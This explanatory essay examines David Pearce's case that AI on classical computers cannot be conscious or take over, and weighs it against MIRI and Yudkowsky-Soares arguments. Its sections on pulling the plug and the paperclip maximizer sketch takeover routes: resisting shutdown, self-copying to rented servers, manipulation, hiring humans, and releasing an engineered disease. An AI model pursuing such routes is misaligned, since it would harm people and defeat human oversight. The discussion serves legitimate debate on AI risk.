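# David Pearce on AI risk, timelines and the future of humans and machines

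## Who David Pearce is and what he expects from AI

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher and a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to change human nature. His best-known work is *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he published online in 1995, in which he argues that biotechnology can and should end suffering in every creature able to feel. In 1998 he and the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Bostrom later helped found the study of existential risks, the threats that could end humanity, and wrote a well-known book about the dangers of runaway AI. Pearce, by contrast, doubts that AI running on today's kind of computer will take over the world. He expects the superintelligent beings of the future to be genetically altered descendants of humans, with AI built into them.

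Almost everything on record about Pearce's early life comes from him. In the interview Sosis and Pearce's *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?* (2022), he describes growing up in Burpham, a village in Surrey, in a family with vegetarians going back to three of his eight great-grandparents. In another interview, Pearce's *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019), he says that at about five he clapped his hands to scare a blackbird off a worm, then felt foolish because the blackbird's nestlings would starve without the worm.

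As a teenager, Pearce read about the brain's pleasure centres. Electrical stimulation of these circuits does not lose its effect with use, which suggested to him that happiness need not fade either. Nobody he told liked the idea of electrodes, and a person who always felt equally wonderful would have no changes in feeling to guide their decisions. He moved on to mood drugs and finally to genes. He won a scholarship to read politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford but left without a degree. He assumed that no one would publish his ideas, until the web made publishers unnecessary. He then wrote the manifesto in about six weeks, soon after the drug selegiline had, by his account, lifted a long depression. Pearce recalls in Plausible Futures' *The Future of Sentience* (2021) that Bostrom read it and got in touch in 1997.

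Pearce is a "lexical" negative utilitarian. He holds that reducing suffering comes before increasing happiness, which counts only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, he illustrates this with Omelas, the fictional city whose people live in joy on condition that one child lives in torment in a basement. Pearce would refuse the bargain no matter how large the city was.

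The standard objection is that, by this reasoning, the best thing anyone could do is destroy the world, since the dead do not suffer. When an interviewer asked Pearce in 2019 whether he would press a button that painlessly ended all life, he only deferred to the wisdom of the Buddha. In 2022, in a conversation with Sosis, he said he would press it. He also insists that the button is a fantasy and that gene editing is the way to deal with suffering in the real world.

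That practical plan is the abolitionist project. Pearce tries to keep it separate from his ethics because he has found that any talk of negative utilitarianism soon turns to blowing up the world and alienates most of the audience. He argues that people can want the plan without sharing his ethics, and that a life without pain should be no more controversial than surgery without pain.

His ethics do affect his attitude to AI, though. Most people who write about AI risk treat human extinction as about the worst thing that could happen. Pearce told Joy that if the pessimists were right, the last unpleasant experience in the world would be near, and added, "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong." (Eliezer Yudkowsky is the researcher best known for predicting that AI will kill everyone.) So his disbelief in a machine takeover is not the usual kind of wishful thinking. But he has spent thirty years on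 a plan that takes centuries and needs humans to carry it out. A takeover would make that plan pointless, which may give him a motive to disbelieve in one, though his motives don't determine whether he is right.

### Hedonic zero and gradients of bliss

Hedonic zero is the neutral point between unpleasant and pleasant experience. The abolitionist project aims to make experiences below it biologically impossible. Pearce uses a number line to explain which experiences would remain.

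In Plausible Futures, Pearce proposes a scale from -10 to +10 for the range of feeling in present life, based on asking people how they feel. He would check their answers against how hard a person or animal will work to get or avoid something, what brain scans show, and how subjects respond to opioid drugs. For a future civilisation, he suggests a range of, "schematically", +70 to +100.

Today's range runs from -10 to +10, while the future range would run from +70 to +100. The width of the future range matters as much as its height. Pain is useful because it is worse than what came before it, and a creature can be guided by differences anywhere on the scale. In a hypothetical case, a burnt hand might drop someone from +95 to +72, and the drop would make them pull the hand away. Pearce calls this "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would still have bad days, and a day at +70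 would be their equivalent of despair.

Some evidence supports the idea that a whole life can sit on one side of zero. Pearce points to people with chronic depression who spend nearly all their time below it, and to a small minority of "hyperthymic" people who spend nearly all their time above it. His favourite example is Jo Cameron, a retired schoolteacher with two rare mutations who reports no anxiety, depression or pain. He concedes in Plausible Futures that she is not an ideal case, because the mutations also impair her body's ability to detect injury, which the gradients are supposed to preserve. There is no comparable evidence for the upper end of the scale. No one has measured a +70, and Pearce himself says that the upper limits of well-being are unknown, so the numbers are best read as a description of what he wants.

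### What he expects

Pearce states three of his four main expectations in the 2025 interview. He states the fourth, about war, most clearly in his essay *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020).

- AI on classical computers, machines that compute with definite 1s and 0s as all current AI hardware does, will not take over the world.
- Superintelligence will arrive in enhanced biological minds, those of humanity's "neurochipped and genetically-enhanced descendants".
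- The gravest threat to civilisation is other humans, above all men who wage war on other men with whatever weapons they have, AI now among them.
- Sentient life has a long future, with at least several more centuries of suffering in it and then, most likely, happiness beyond anything people can now imagine.

The first two rest on a theory of consciousness. Pearce thinks that a classical computer cannot join many separate pieces of experience into one mind, so an AI has no conscious subject, however cleverly it behaves. He calls such systems zombies. He also sets an unusually high bar for superintelligence. He thinks only "full-spectrum" superintelligence deserves the name, and it has to surpass humans in exploring and understanding conscious experience as well as in formal reasoning.

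A machine could outdo every human scientist, general and politician and still not meet that definition, so no such feat would count against his second expectation. His first expectation is easier to refute, because a machine that seized power would prove it wrong whether or not the machine was conscious.

When Sosis asked about the future of humanity, Pearce said he feared nuclear war this century, then repeated his old prediction that the last experience below hedonic zero will occur a few centuries from now. The two are in tension, since both can happen only if enough of civilisation survives the war to go on editing genes. Neither Sosis nor Pearce pursued the point.

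### Fusion, replacement or co-evolution

*Humans and Intelligent Machines* is where Pearce sets his forecast beside its rivals. He sorts the possibilities under three words.

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, forecasts a fusion of humans and machines, based on the exponential growth of computer power. He expects brain implants to let people join their minds to AI. By around the middle of this century, he thinks engineers will understand the brain well enough to copy it, and people will begin to scan themselves and move into digital hardware, which futurists call mind uploading. After that, he expects the difference between biological and non-biological machines to hardly matter, and a person will be able to live as long as their data lasts.

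Replacement goes back to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good conceived in 1965. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with his warnings, developed it. A program that can improve its own code becomes better at improving it, so its progress accelerates. Brains cannot keep up, because evolution changes them over thousands of generations while software can copy and edit itself immediately. Estimates of how long the runaway phase would take range from minutes to months. MIRI holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), so the resulting machine might use up the Earth, people included, to make paperclips because it has no other goal. Pearce also includes under replacement the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicts that machines will win a war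 against humans later this century.

Pearce himself expects humans and AI to co-evolve. In his view, AI will keep improving but remain a tool that never becomes conscious. People will use it to edit their genes and extend their minds, then use their greater intelligence to build better tools, and so on until they are superintelligent themselves.

MIRI worried about whether a superintelligence would be friendly to humans, but Pearce takes "friendly AI" to mean AI that is friendly to all sentient life. He suggests that "human-friendly" may one day sound as odd as "cannibal-friendly". He notes that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who cannot yet talk.

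Pearce's co-evolution and Kurzweil's fusion are more alike than they sound. Pearce accepts implants and thinks that some merging of humans with smart software is plausible and "perhaps inevitable", but he rejects uploading. His dispute with Kurzweil is therefore about whether a mind can run on a classical computer, and he does not rule out that quantum computers of the distant future might host minds. His dispute with MIRI is harder to settle by asking whether machines can have minds, because a machine would not obviously need one to replace people.

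The three headings also omit some possible outcomes. People might keep AI as a tool and leave their genes alone, or they might gradually lose control to many ordinary systems without an intelligence explosion. So even a good argument against fusion and replacement is not by itself an argument for co-evolution.

### The sources and their dates

The essay is hard to date. Gouveia (2020) published it as chapter 4 of an edited volume, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and summarised its conclusion a little more cautiously than Pearce might: only co-evolution "may be plausible". The copy on Pearce's website is headed as a preprint of that chapter but ends with the line "2012, last updated 2026". His other chapter on the subject, "The Biointelligence Explosion", also dates from 2012 and appeared in an academic volume on the technological singularity. Much of the essay looks that old. Its main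 examples of machine intelligence are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and Watson, IBM's quiz-show system. Pearce does not mark which sentences he has revised since 2012, so the 2026 date is a poor reason to read the essay as his verdict on language models.

The two chapters are still the fullest account of his reasoning, and his only major statements on AI that went through an outside editor. The interviews are shorter but easier to date. Pearce keeps copies on his own site and sometimes adds to them. The 2022 interview now has a postscript from August 2024, which in this case is clearly labelled. The interviews also need to be read with the audience in mind. Pearce told Sosis that he separates what he advocates from what he predicts. To a conservative audience he stresses that people could become happier and keep their values, relationships and preferences.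 But he expects their descendants to live in states of consciousness that no one alive would recognise, so quoting the reassuring version as a forecast misreads him. His talks and debates survive mostly as recordings, which are useful for hearing how he answers live objections but less so for checking exact wording.

Pearce collects his social-media posts on his site, with one page for each year. They are by far the best source for his current opinions, but also the messiest part of the record. Most entries have no exact date. A typical one from 2026 starts with a headline or someone else's remark, adds a line or two of comment, and ends with a prompt that he has put to a dozen chatbots, with the better answers marked "strong". In one entry, Elon Musk announces that humanity has entered the Singularity, and Pearce's only contribution is the complaint beneath it that suffering continues as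 before. Many of the prompts refer to "David Pearce" in the third person, so a sentence about what Pearce believes may be a question he typed into a chatbot.

Chatbot text also appears elsewhere. The web copy of the 2020 essay links to a version of "The Biointelligence Explosion" as conceived by ChatGPT. In 2026 his book catalogue advertised 2,001 titles, including forthcoming ones, and he admitted that the covers were being produced faster than the books. A title in the catalogue therefore doesn't prove that he wrote the text, or that the text exists. It is safest to attribute a view to Pearce only where he writes in the first person or is clearly answering a correspondent, and to check it where possible against his interview with Joy, which has a date and a named questioner.

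## Why he doubts that AI will take over: the argument from consciousness

Pearce's case against an AI takeover is spread across the 2020 essay, conference slides and many posts. Put in order, his points form a six-step argument.

1. A mind needs phenomenal binding, the joining of many separate bits of experience into one experience that a single subject has.
2. Classical computers cannot bind.
3. So an AI that runs on a classical computer has no access to experience, or to what Pearce calls the empirical realm.
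4. General superintelligence needs that access.
5. So such an AI cannot be a full-spectrum superintelligence.
6. So it is unlikely to take over.

He devotes most of his writing to the first three steps, which concern whether a machine can be conscious, and defends the last three more briefly. Someone could accept all his claims about consciousness and still reject his conclusion about takeover.

### Mind dust

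Pearce starts from a puzzle that the psychologist William James described in 1890. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each a separate cell. Even if every neuron had a tiny experience of its own, it is unclear why these would combine into one person's experience of a sunset. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce compares this to 1.3 billion Chinese people joining hands and suddenly becoming a single mind. He thinks that without some further ingredient, a brain would contain only "mind dust".

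He then applies the same idea to a computer. If every 1 and 0 were replaced with a speck of experience and the program ran as before, the specks would stay separate, however fast or complex the program. Engineers depend on that separateness because a bit has to be definitely 1 or definitely 0, and they design error correction to remove any quantum blurring between the two. So for Pearce, the feature that makes digital computers work also prevents them from becoming conscious minds. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, Pearce (2026) told a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley that people are creating "alien intelligences, and soon quasi-superintelligences, but not alien minds".

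Brains must therefore do something that computers don't. The neurons that respond to an object's colour, edges and motion sit in different places, and a common idea is that they bind these features by firing in sync. Pearce thinks this only restates the puzzle. He conjectures that the neurons briefly enter a quantum superposition, a physical state that combines several possibilities at once. A superposition is one state, not a collection of parts, so he thinks it can be one experience. This step also assumes that experience is what physical stuff is in itself, which Pearce says may very well be false.

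Pearce's evidence that binding matters comes from rare disorders. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time. People with integrative agnosia see lines, colours and textures but struggle to combine them into a whole object. In posts on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce points out how badly these conditions disable people and concludes that binding is the "computational superpower" of animals.

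The disorders are good evidence that brains combine features and that combining them helps, but they are no evidence that the process is quantum. Pearce criticises the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for confusing phenomenal binding with functional binding, which means combining information so that a system can use it. But a patient who can't put a face together has lost both, so we can't tell from such a case which loss causes the impairment. A driverless car does functional binding when it merges data from cameras, radar and lasers into one model of the street, and this works whether or not the car experiences anything.

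### Too brief to matter?

The main objection to the quantum conjecture is that superpositions in a warm, wet brain vanish too fast. Collisions with surrounding ions and water molecules destroy them, a process that physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this takes between 10<sup>-13</sup> and 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

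Pearce accepts this physics. He assumes for the sake of argument that superpositions last about a femtosecond (10<sup>-15</sup> seconds), and treats each one as a frame in a film that runs at around a quadrillion frames per second. He suggests that minds don't notice these frames, just as viewers don't notice the frames of an ordinary film. The content of the frames could still change slowly, over thousandths of a second, as textbook neuroscience requires.

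It's a clever answer, but it leaves very little time for anything to happen within a frame. Light travels about 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, less than a tenth of the width of a typical neuron's cell body. Tegmark's figure for how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing, which is close to what Pearce needs, is at the short end of the range, a hundred thousand times shorter than a femtosecond. It is hard to see how such a state could affect which neuron fires next. Pearce grants in the essay that the real dispute is whether natural selection could have made any computational use of these states.

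He proposes to settle the question with molecular matter-wave interferometry. In these experiments, physicists let a molecule take several paths at once and look for the interference pattern that only a superposition produces. Pearce predicts that a far more sensitive version, applied to a brain, would detect superpositions whose structure exactly matches what the person is experiencing, and he would be wrong if it detected only noise.

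Pearce says nobody has run this test. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he writes that he tried to design an experiment using lab-grown "mini-brains" but found the technicalities too daunting. He deserves credit for naming a result that would refute him, which few philosophers of mind do. He also told an audience in Berkeley to believe his claims about digital zombies only if experiments confirm them, so by his own standard nobody should believe them yet.

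A reader can doubt Pearce's claim that computers aren't conscious without believing that they are. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we don't know, and he expects that people will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before they find out. Schwitzgebel's position seems better supported by the evidence. But we can assess Pearce's argument about risk without settling the question, because its weakest steps come after the claim that computers aren't conscious.

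### Does superintelligence need experience?

Suppose, then, that Pearce is right and no classical computer will ever feel anything. Why should that limit its intelligence?

He has three reasons. First, experience is part of the world, so a system that can't grasp it has a huge gap in its knowledge. He compares such a system to a person others call intelligent who could never understand basic arithmetic. Second, consciousness has physical effects. If it had none, people could never talk about it, since talking is a physical act. Third, he thinks pain and pleasure show what matters, and a system that can't tell the important from the trivial is at best a savant or a tool.

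The point about talking shows that consciousness has effects in humans, but something else might still be able to produce the same effects. Pearce himself gave a counterexample in 2025, when he wrote that AI can already talk more intelligently about consciousness than almost all sentient beings. His explanation is that language models learned from texts that conscious people wrote. That is surely right, but it implies that a system without experience can get the results of experience from people who have it.

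Chess is a similar problem for his argument. A grandmaster sees the board as a unified scene and may feel dread at a coming attack, and those experiences may well help. Stockfish, a chess program, evaluates enormous numbers of positions and beats every human, yet Pearce thinks it experiences nothing. He uses the example himself, saying that healthy people outperform people with binding disorders, but "zombie Stockfish outperforms us all." Even if binding is how animals became good at things, other systems may not need it.

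Pearce gives some cases where he expects the lack of conscious experience to show in behaviour. When a correspondent asked him in 2026 whether a very accurate classical simulation of a worm's brain would behave differently from the real one, he said it probably would. He also predicts that if surgeons replaced the neurons in V4, a brain area that colour vision depends on, with silicon parts that seemed to do the same job, the patient would never see colour again and would complain about it.

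These predictions are useful because an observer can test them without quantum interferometry. The one about the worm is more practical, because the nematode *C. elegans*, which Pearce believes has a mind, has only 302 neurons. If a classical simulation matched the worm's behaviour in every situation, he would have to give up the idea that binding affects that behaviour in a way no computer can copy. A mismatch would be weaker evidence for his view, since the simulation might just have left something out.

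Pearce has no example of a task that matters for power and that only a conscious mind can do. His usual example is exploring consciousness itself, such as by taking an unfamiliar psychedelic and finding out what it is like. In 2026 he asked chatbots to identify a task on which binding would beat any classical computation. He is right to look for such a task, and his argument badly needs one.

### The paperclip maximizer and "Autistic AI"

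In MIRI's example, the paperclip maximizer is a machine that uses up the Earth to make paperclips. It acquires metal and energy because they let it make more paperclips, and it stops people from switching it off because then there would be fewer. It does this without hating anyone or being told to seek power.

The example depends on MIRI's orthogonality thesis, which Pearce traces to the view that judgements of value are neither true nor false, so no goal can be a mistake. He disagrees, holding that agony is bad in itself and that anyone who fully understands agony knows this. He argues that a full-spectrum superintelligence would understand it too, and so would not turn suffering or happy creatures into paperclips.

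Pearce titled his reply to Yudkowsky's scenario "Autistic AI". In the 2020 essay he uses "autistic", in quotation marks, for the "mind-blind" rationality that he thinks IQ tests measure, as opposed to skill at understanding other minds. The word is a poor choice even for his purposes, because autistic people have experiences, unlike the machines he describes.

But his view of value doesn't help against the machine in the thought experiment. Pearce thinks a mind that understands agony will see that it matters. An AI that can't feel agony lacks that understanding, so it has no such reason to stop. If he is right about both value and consciousness, a digital paperclip maximizer becomes more plausible. He seems to see this. In 2026 he wrote that zombie AI "could indifferently tile the cosmos with paperclips, dolorium, or hedonium" (the last two are matter arranged to produce the most suffering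 or the most bliss) and added that this is a problem.

### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the best-known version of the opposing case in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards particular outcomes. Engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting vast quantities of numbers until it does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue later.

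Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training that rewards success at hard tasks will tend to produce systems that persistently pursue goals, but not necessarily the goals the developers intended. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with goals nobody chose would find uses for the matter and energy that people need, and would be better than people at getting them. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it steers towards it, and their argument doesn't require the AI to feel a desire.

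Pearce responded before reading the book and said it might change his mind. He pointed to AI's "hardwired ignorance of the entire empirical realm" and wrote that people who predict doom must make a convincing case for epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. By this he meant the "irrelevance or redundancy" of consciousness to general intelligence.

Pearce's challenge works only if irrelevance and redundancy go together, and they don't have to. To show that consciousness is irrelevant, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to prove that it does nothing in anyone, which is close to hopeless for the reason Pearce gives. Redundancy is a much weaker claim, that machines can do without consciousness what humans use it to do. Yudkowsky and Soares need this to be true only of the tasks that a takeover involves.

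Those tasks would include planning, hacking, manufacturing and persuasion. Planning means searching through possible actions and their results, hacking means finding mistakes in software, and manufacturing depends on physics, chemistry and the control of machines. None of these obviously requires knowing what pain feels like, and Pearce himself wrote in 2026 that zombie AI now outperforms humans in most cognitive domains.

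Persuasion is Pearce's best case, because people act on feelings. But a system can learn what moves people without having feelings itself, just as a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn what triggers and relieves one. When the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested, after talking with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, that it might be conscious, Pearce told him he had been "hoodwinked". If Pearce is right, a machine without consciousness persuaded a scientist that it might be conscious.

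### Pulling the plug

In the essay, Pearce also makes the more practical argument that anyone who dislikes a computer can switch it off at the mains. To stop them, an AI would have to watch people everywhere and respond in real time, since no computer could work out in advance what everyone will do. Doing so would mean running a unified model of the world, which he thinks requires solving the binding problem. He notes that a bumblebee far outperforms Alpha Dog, a four-legged robot, on open ground.

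This assumes that the AI sits in one place, that people know it is dangerous, and that they agree to act. Unplugging one machine wouldn't stop a program that had copied itself to thousands of rented servers. Such a program wouldn't have to predict everyone's behaviour either, just as a burglar doesn't. As for the unified model, Pearce says in the same passage that an agent that couldn't simulate the world in real time couldn't even take an IQ test. Chatbots now answer IQ-test questions easily. If they can simulate the world this way, doing so doesn't require phenomenal binding. If they can't, general problem-solving depends on such simulation less than he thought.

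He supports the argument with a parable in which humans are characters in a computer simulation and become very clever overnight. Their chances of breaking out and taking over the world of the people running it seem hopeless, and Pearce thinks that software would face similar obstacles to taking over our world. But simulated people would have no contact with the world outside, whereas AI systems run on physical computers in our world, and people give them email accounts, money and laboratory equipment.

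Pearce could make a stronger reply based on novelty. Machines learn about feelings from records of what conscious people have already said and done. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but in a fight for control, people would act out of terror, love or pain in ways those records don't cover. A system that had never felt any of these might misjudge people when a mistake would be fatal. If, as Pearce hopes, people were also using implants and edited genes to enter states of mind that no text describes, the records would become a worse and worse guide.

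That is a reason to expect the machine to make mistakes, but it could make them and still win. It only has to misjudge people less badly than they misjudge it, and people often misjudge each other even though they are conscious. Some routes to power would require almost no understanding of people. A system that released an engineered disease, for example, wouldn't need to know how its victims felt.

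Pearce even describes a way around the obstacle. In 2026, commenting on a dish of human brain cells playing the video game *Doom*, he suggested that zombie AI could add a "sentient module". The AI could never share the module's experience, but the module could presumably do anything a conscious mind can. An AI could also pay people to help. So even if some part of a takeover needed experience, the AI itself wouldn't need to have it.

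### What he still claims

None of this has changed Pearce's mind much. After a conference in San Francisco in February 2026, he wrote that language models and the agents built from them "won't be staging a zombie coup". He also said that year that a few AI risks are too nasty to put in print, but that "most are moonshine". In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he said he did not mean to downplay the risks from AI, "some of which we've barely glimpsed". He rarely says which risks he means, partly because he worries that describing the worst ones could make them more likely. That may be prudent, but it leaves readers unable to check his claim that most of the risks are moonshine.

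If AI turns out to be insentient but highly capable, the fifth step of Pearce's argument still holds, because a system with no experience can't explore experience. But his conclusion about takeover doesn't follow. His 2024 slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, define artificial superintelligence as software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks, under the heading of zombie intelligence. A machine could meet his definition, take control of the world and still fall short of "full-spectrum".

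His moral conclusion, that such a machine would have no welfare of its own to protect, also still holds. But if he is wrong about binding, people could cause digital suffering without noticing. When pressed, he is more careful about the limits of what such a machine could do than his slogans suggest. He told one correspondent in 2026 that he is "very cautious" about setting upper bounds on zombie intelligence, and that he is confident only that AI on classical computers will never become a subject of experience.

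## Where he sees the main dangers: evidence from evolution and history

Pearce sees men, rather than a machine takeover, as the main danger, and has done so for at least fourteen years. In *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?* (2012), he traced the greatest risk to "male human primates" waging war, as evolution "designed" them to do. In a 2026 HedWeb post about runaway AI, he wrote that "the only intelligent systems that scare me are male human primates."

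### Male coalitions and nuclear weapons

Pearce claims that natural selection disposed men to band together and fight other bands of men, and that they can now do so with thermonuclear weapons. He offers little argument for the evolutionary claim, but biologists have a standard explanation. A male who takes mates or territory from his rivals can father many more offspring, whereas a female would gain fewer from conquest because pregnancy and nursing limit how many she can have. Attacking in a group also lowers the risk, because the attackers can wait until they outnumber their victim.

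Pearce says that female chimpanzees, like women, don't wage territorial war. The chimpanzee record mostly supports him. In 2014 the anthropologist Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled observations from 18 chimpanzee communities and counted 152 known or suspected killings. Males made up 92% of the attackers, and about two-thirds of the killings happened during attacks on another community. But the same researchers found only one suspected killing among bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, so we can't tell from our ancestry alone how warlike men have to be.

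History supports the claim less well, because a fixed disposition can't explain why the amount of war changes so much. Sweden fought one war after another in the seventeenth century but has not gone to war with a neighbour since 1814, and that change didn't require any genetic change in Swedish men. Pearce could fairly reply that nuclear weapons make even rare wars too dangerous, but this puts more of the blame on the weapons and the institutions that control them than on male nature.

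In 2012 Pearce feared that people were "sleepwalking towards the abyss" and that tens or possibly hundreds of millions might die in a thermonuclear war. In 2026 he wrote that we are "sleepwalking to Armageddon", again with hundreds of millions of casualties in mind. He gave no probability either time, and his most exact date was the "this century" he gave Sosis, so fourteen years without a nuclear war neither support nor refute his warnings. He asked nine chatbots for their "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe from AI, and published their answers, which ranged from about 2% to 20%. He gave no figure of his own, but remarked half-jokingly that his p(doom) had "somewhat increased" after automated moderation at Meta deleted his Facebook account.

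### An all-female world government

Pearce's remedy has changed more than his diagnosis. In 2012 he suggested that states hand their monopoly of violence to the United Nations, though he "wouldn't count on" it happening before Armageddon. By 2026 he was proposing a democratically elected world government made up entirely of women, with men only advising, to last until people edit their genes.

He asks readers to set feminism aside and treat this as a technical question about the odds of war between heavily armed states. He expects a "dramatic reduction" in the risk because, he says, women don't start wars of territorial aggression, though they can be just as vicious as men in other ways.

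*Queens* (2020), by the economist Oeindrila Dube and the political scientist S. P. Harish, is the best-known test of a related idea. It covers 193 reigns in Europe between 1480 and 1913, fewer than one in five of them by queens. Comparing queens directly with kings could mislead, since a country might have been readier to accept a queen in quiet times, or in a crisis, so Dube and Harish used accidents of birth. A queen was less likely to come to the throne if the previous monarch's first child was a boy, and more likely if the previous monarch had a sister. Neither accident should affect war except through the ruler's sex, so if wars were more common when these accidents made a queen more likely, the ruler's sex was probably the reason.

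Wars did become more common under queens. The most quoted figure, from an early version of Dube and Harish's study, is that queens were 27% more likely than kings to wage war. Other states attacked unmarried queens more often than unmarried kings, while married queens attacked other states more often than married kings did. Dube and Harish suggest that married queens were better able to fight because they gave their husbands real work in government or the army, which kings seldom did with their wives.

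These results count against the idea that putting a woman in charge of one state makes it peaceful. They are much weaker evidence about putting women in charge of every state, because the queens inherited their thrones, relied on male generals and ministers, and faced mostly male rivals. The attacks on unmarried queens fit Pearce's view if kings saw a woman alone on the throne as an easy target. The attacks by married queens are harder for him to explain, although the study can't fully separate a queen's own wishes from those of the men around her. No period of history has had only female rulers, so nobody can test his proposal directly.

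The proposal also combines world government with rule by women, and the world government may matter more. A single government has no foreign state to fight, whoever runs it. The sex of its leaders would still matter for civil war and repression, but Pearce offers no evidence about those. The men who now control nuclear weapons would also have to give them up first, and if they were willing to do that, much of the danger would already have passed.

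### Attackers with better tools

Pearce takes human misuse of AI more seriously than a machine rebellion. In 2026 he shared a *Wall Street Journal* report that some chatbots would give users dangerous information about biological weapons, and called it disturbing. He wondered, jokingly, whether AI companies would soon ban negative utilitarians, "even NUs who talk the sanctity of life". But the concern is serious, since a negative utilitarian who thinks ending all life would be a kindness should obviously be kept away from such weapons.

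Someone who releases an engineered disease doesn't fit Pearce's theory of war, though. He worries about coalitions of men who fight for territory and status, whereas this person might act alone and for unrelated reasons. An all-female world government wouldn't remove that threat, although any world government might police it better than rival states do.

Dangerous humans and harmless machines also can't be cleanly separated when AI makes the humans more capable. If male aggression has stayed the same for thousands of years, something else must make it more dangerous now, such as weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. AI can supply some of that knowledge. Someone who accepted everything Pearce says about men would therefore have a good reason to restrict what AI systems can do, and could do so long before anyone edited the genes for aggression.

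Pearce mentions a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. He asks what might have happened if the researchers had been testing the models' abilities in biology. A disaster of that kind would require only a capable system and people who had misjudged it, not an aggressive man or a machine with a mind.

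### A catastrophe already under way

Pearce, though, thinks the worst thing in the world is already happening. He linked to an article about the common ancestor of all life on Earth, which lived about 4.2 billion years ago, and asked, "How did this existential catastrophe begin?" He was applying a phrase that usually means the end of humanity to the origin of life.

His two main examples are factory farming and wild nature. He points out that most pigs die in gas chambers and that most wild animals die young, from hunger or predation. He thinks cultured meat will probably replace animal farming later this century, and that people will ban what remains of it once they can do so without giving anything up. In his interview with Joy, he called nature the harder problem because people would first have to agree that it needs changing.

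Surveys give some support to his view that convenience is the obstacle. In *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge*, Magnus Vinding cites a 2017 American survey in which more than 60% of people agreed that factory farming was one of the world's most important social issues. Most people still buy factory-farmed products.

Pearce also fears that people will take suffering to other worlds. When enthusiasts for rapid AI progress speak of a duty to spread consciousness through the universe, he replies that they should first remove the biology of suffering on Earth. But he thinks biological humans will almost certainly never travel between the stars. If so, only machines could carry life that far or rescue any animals already suffering there, though he leans towards thinking that life is extremely rare, so there may be none to rescue. What AI does would then decide whether suffering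 spreads beyond the solar system, even if no AI ever feels anything.

### "Awfully convenient"

The worst of these possibilities are futures with suffering on a vast scale, which researchers call suffering risks, or s-risks. In 2025 a reader asked Pearce whether the organisations that study s-risks should close. He said no, but told them to "think before you publish". He worries most about "agential" s-risks, in which somebody causes the suffering on purpose, perhaps with the help of AI.

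His own answer to s-risks is the abolitionist project. He thinks it would "nullify the nastier s-risks", because no tyrant or sadist could torture a creature that can't feel anything below hedonic zero. But he admits that this reasoning is "awfully convenient", since it makes the plan he already favoured the best protection against the worst futures.

There are better reasons for doubt than its convenience. Pearce estimates that the project will take centuries, but an s-risk involving AI might arrive in decades. People who know how to remove the capacity for pain would also know a good deal about restoring it. Pearce told Joy that multiple genetic safeguards could stop pain from ever returning. They might work against accidents and mutations, but a malicious person with the same tools could try to undo them.

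In a separate post, Vinding makes a fuller case, giving four reasons not to make the abolitionist project the top priority. He edited a 2017 collection of Pearce's writings, agrees that reducing suffering should come first, and also doubts that digital computers will become sentient, so their dispute is about priorities.

- Some studies suggest that people who have suffered become more empathetic, so removing the capacity to suffer from humans may be a poor place to start. If people are going to edit genes, compassion might be a better target.
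- The main obstacle is what people value and are willing to do, more than technology.
- Most of the suffering to be expected in the future may lie in a few terrible outcomes. Someone who wants to raise tax revenue concentrates on the rich, because they have most of the money, and by the same logic someone who wants to reduce suffering should concentrate on the worst futures.
- "Abolition" may appeal to a known bias. People tend to prefer helping ten out of ten individuals to helping ten out of a hundred, though the benefit is the same.

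The third reason is the strongest. If campaigning for the project brought its completion forward by a century, it would prevent an immense amount of suffering, but only in a future that was already going well. Vinding says he and Pearce both accept that avoiding the worst outcomes is plausibly the main priority, so Pearce needs to explain why gene editing is among the best ways to avoid them.

One possible reply is that eradicating smallpox was the surest way to stop it from spreading into space. Vinding answers that smallpox was far simpler to eradicate because it had no useful function in the body. Another is that people neglect suffering because they think nothing can be done, and that a technical plan would change their minds. Vinding's counterexample is factory farming, which people know how to end but mostly still pay for.

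He grants that the project inspires people, himself included, and he rates campaigning for it above most other things a person could do. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the project an answer to s-risks.

Pearce has conceded part of the first reason too. In 2026 he wrote that people who are happy by nature may struggle to see why suffering is urgent. Vinding would keep a minimal unpleasant feeling as a reminder. Pearce instead suggests building in a painless sense of "hyper-urgency" that switches on when needed.

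### If the machines can suffer

The abolitionist project would also miss any suffering in computers, which have no genes to edit. Pearce thinks computers don't suffer, because classical computers can't bind experiences into a mind. But before a talk in London in 2025, he wrote that people who deny digital suffering must make sure they "aren't making a morally catastrophic error".

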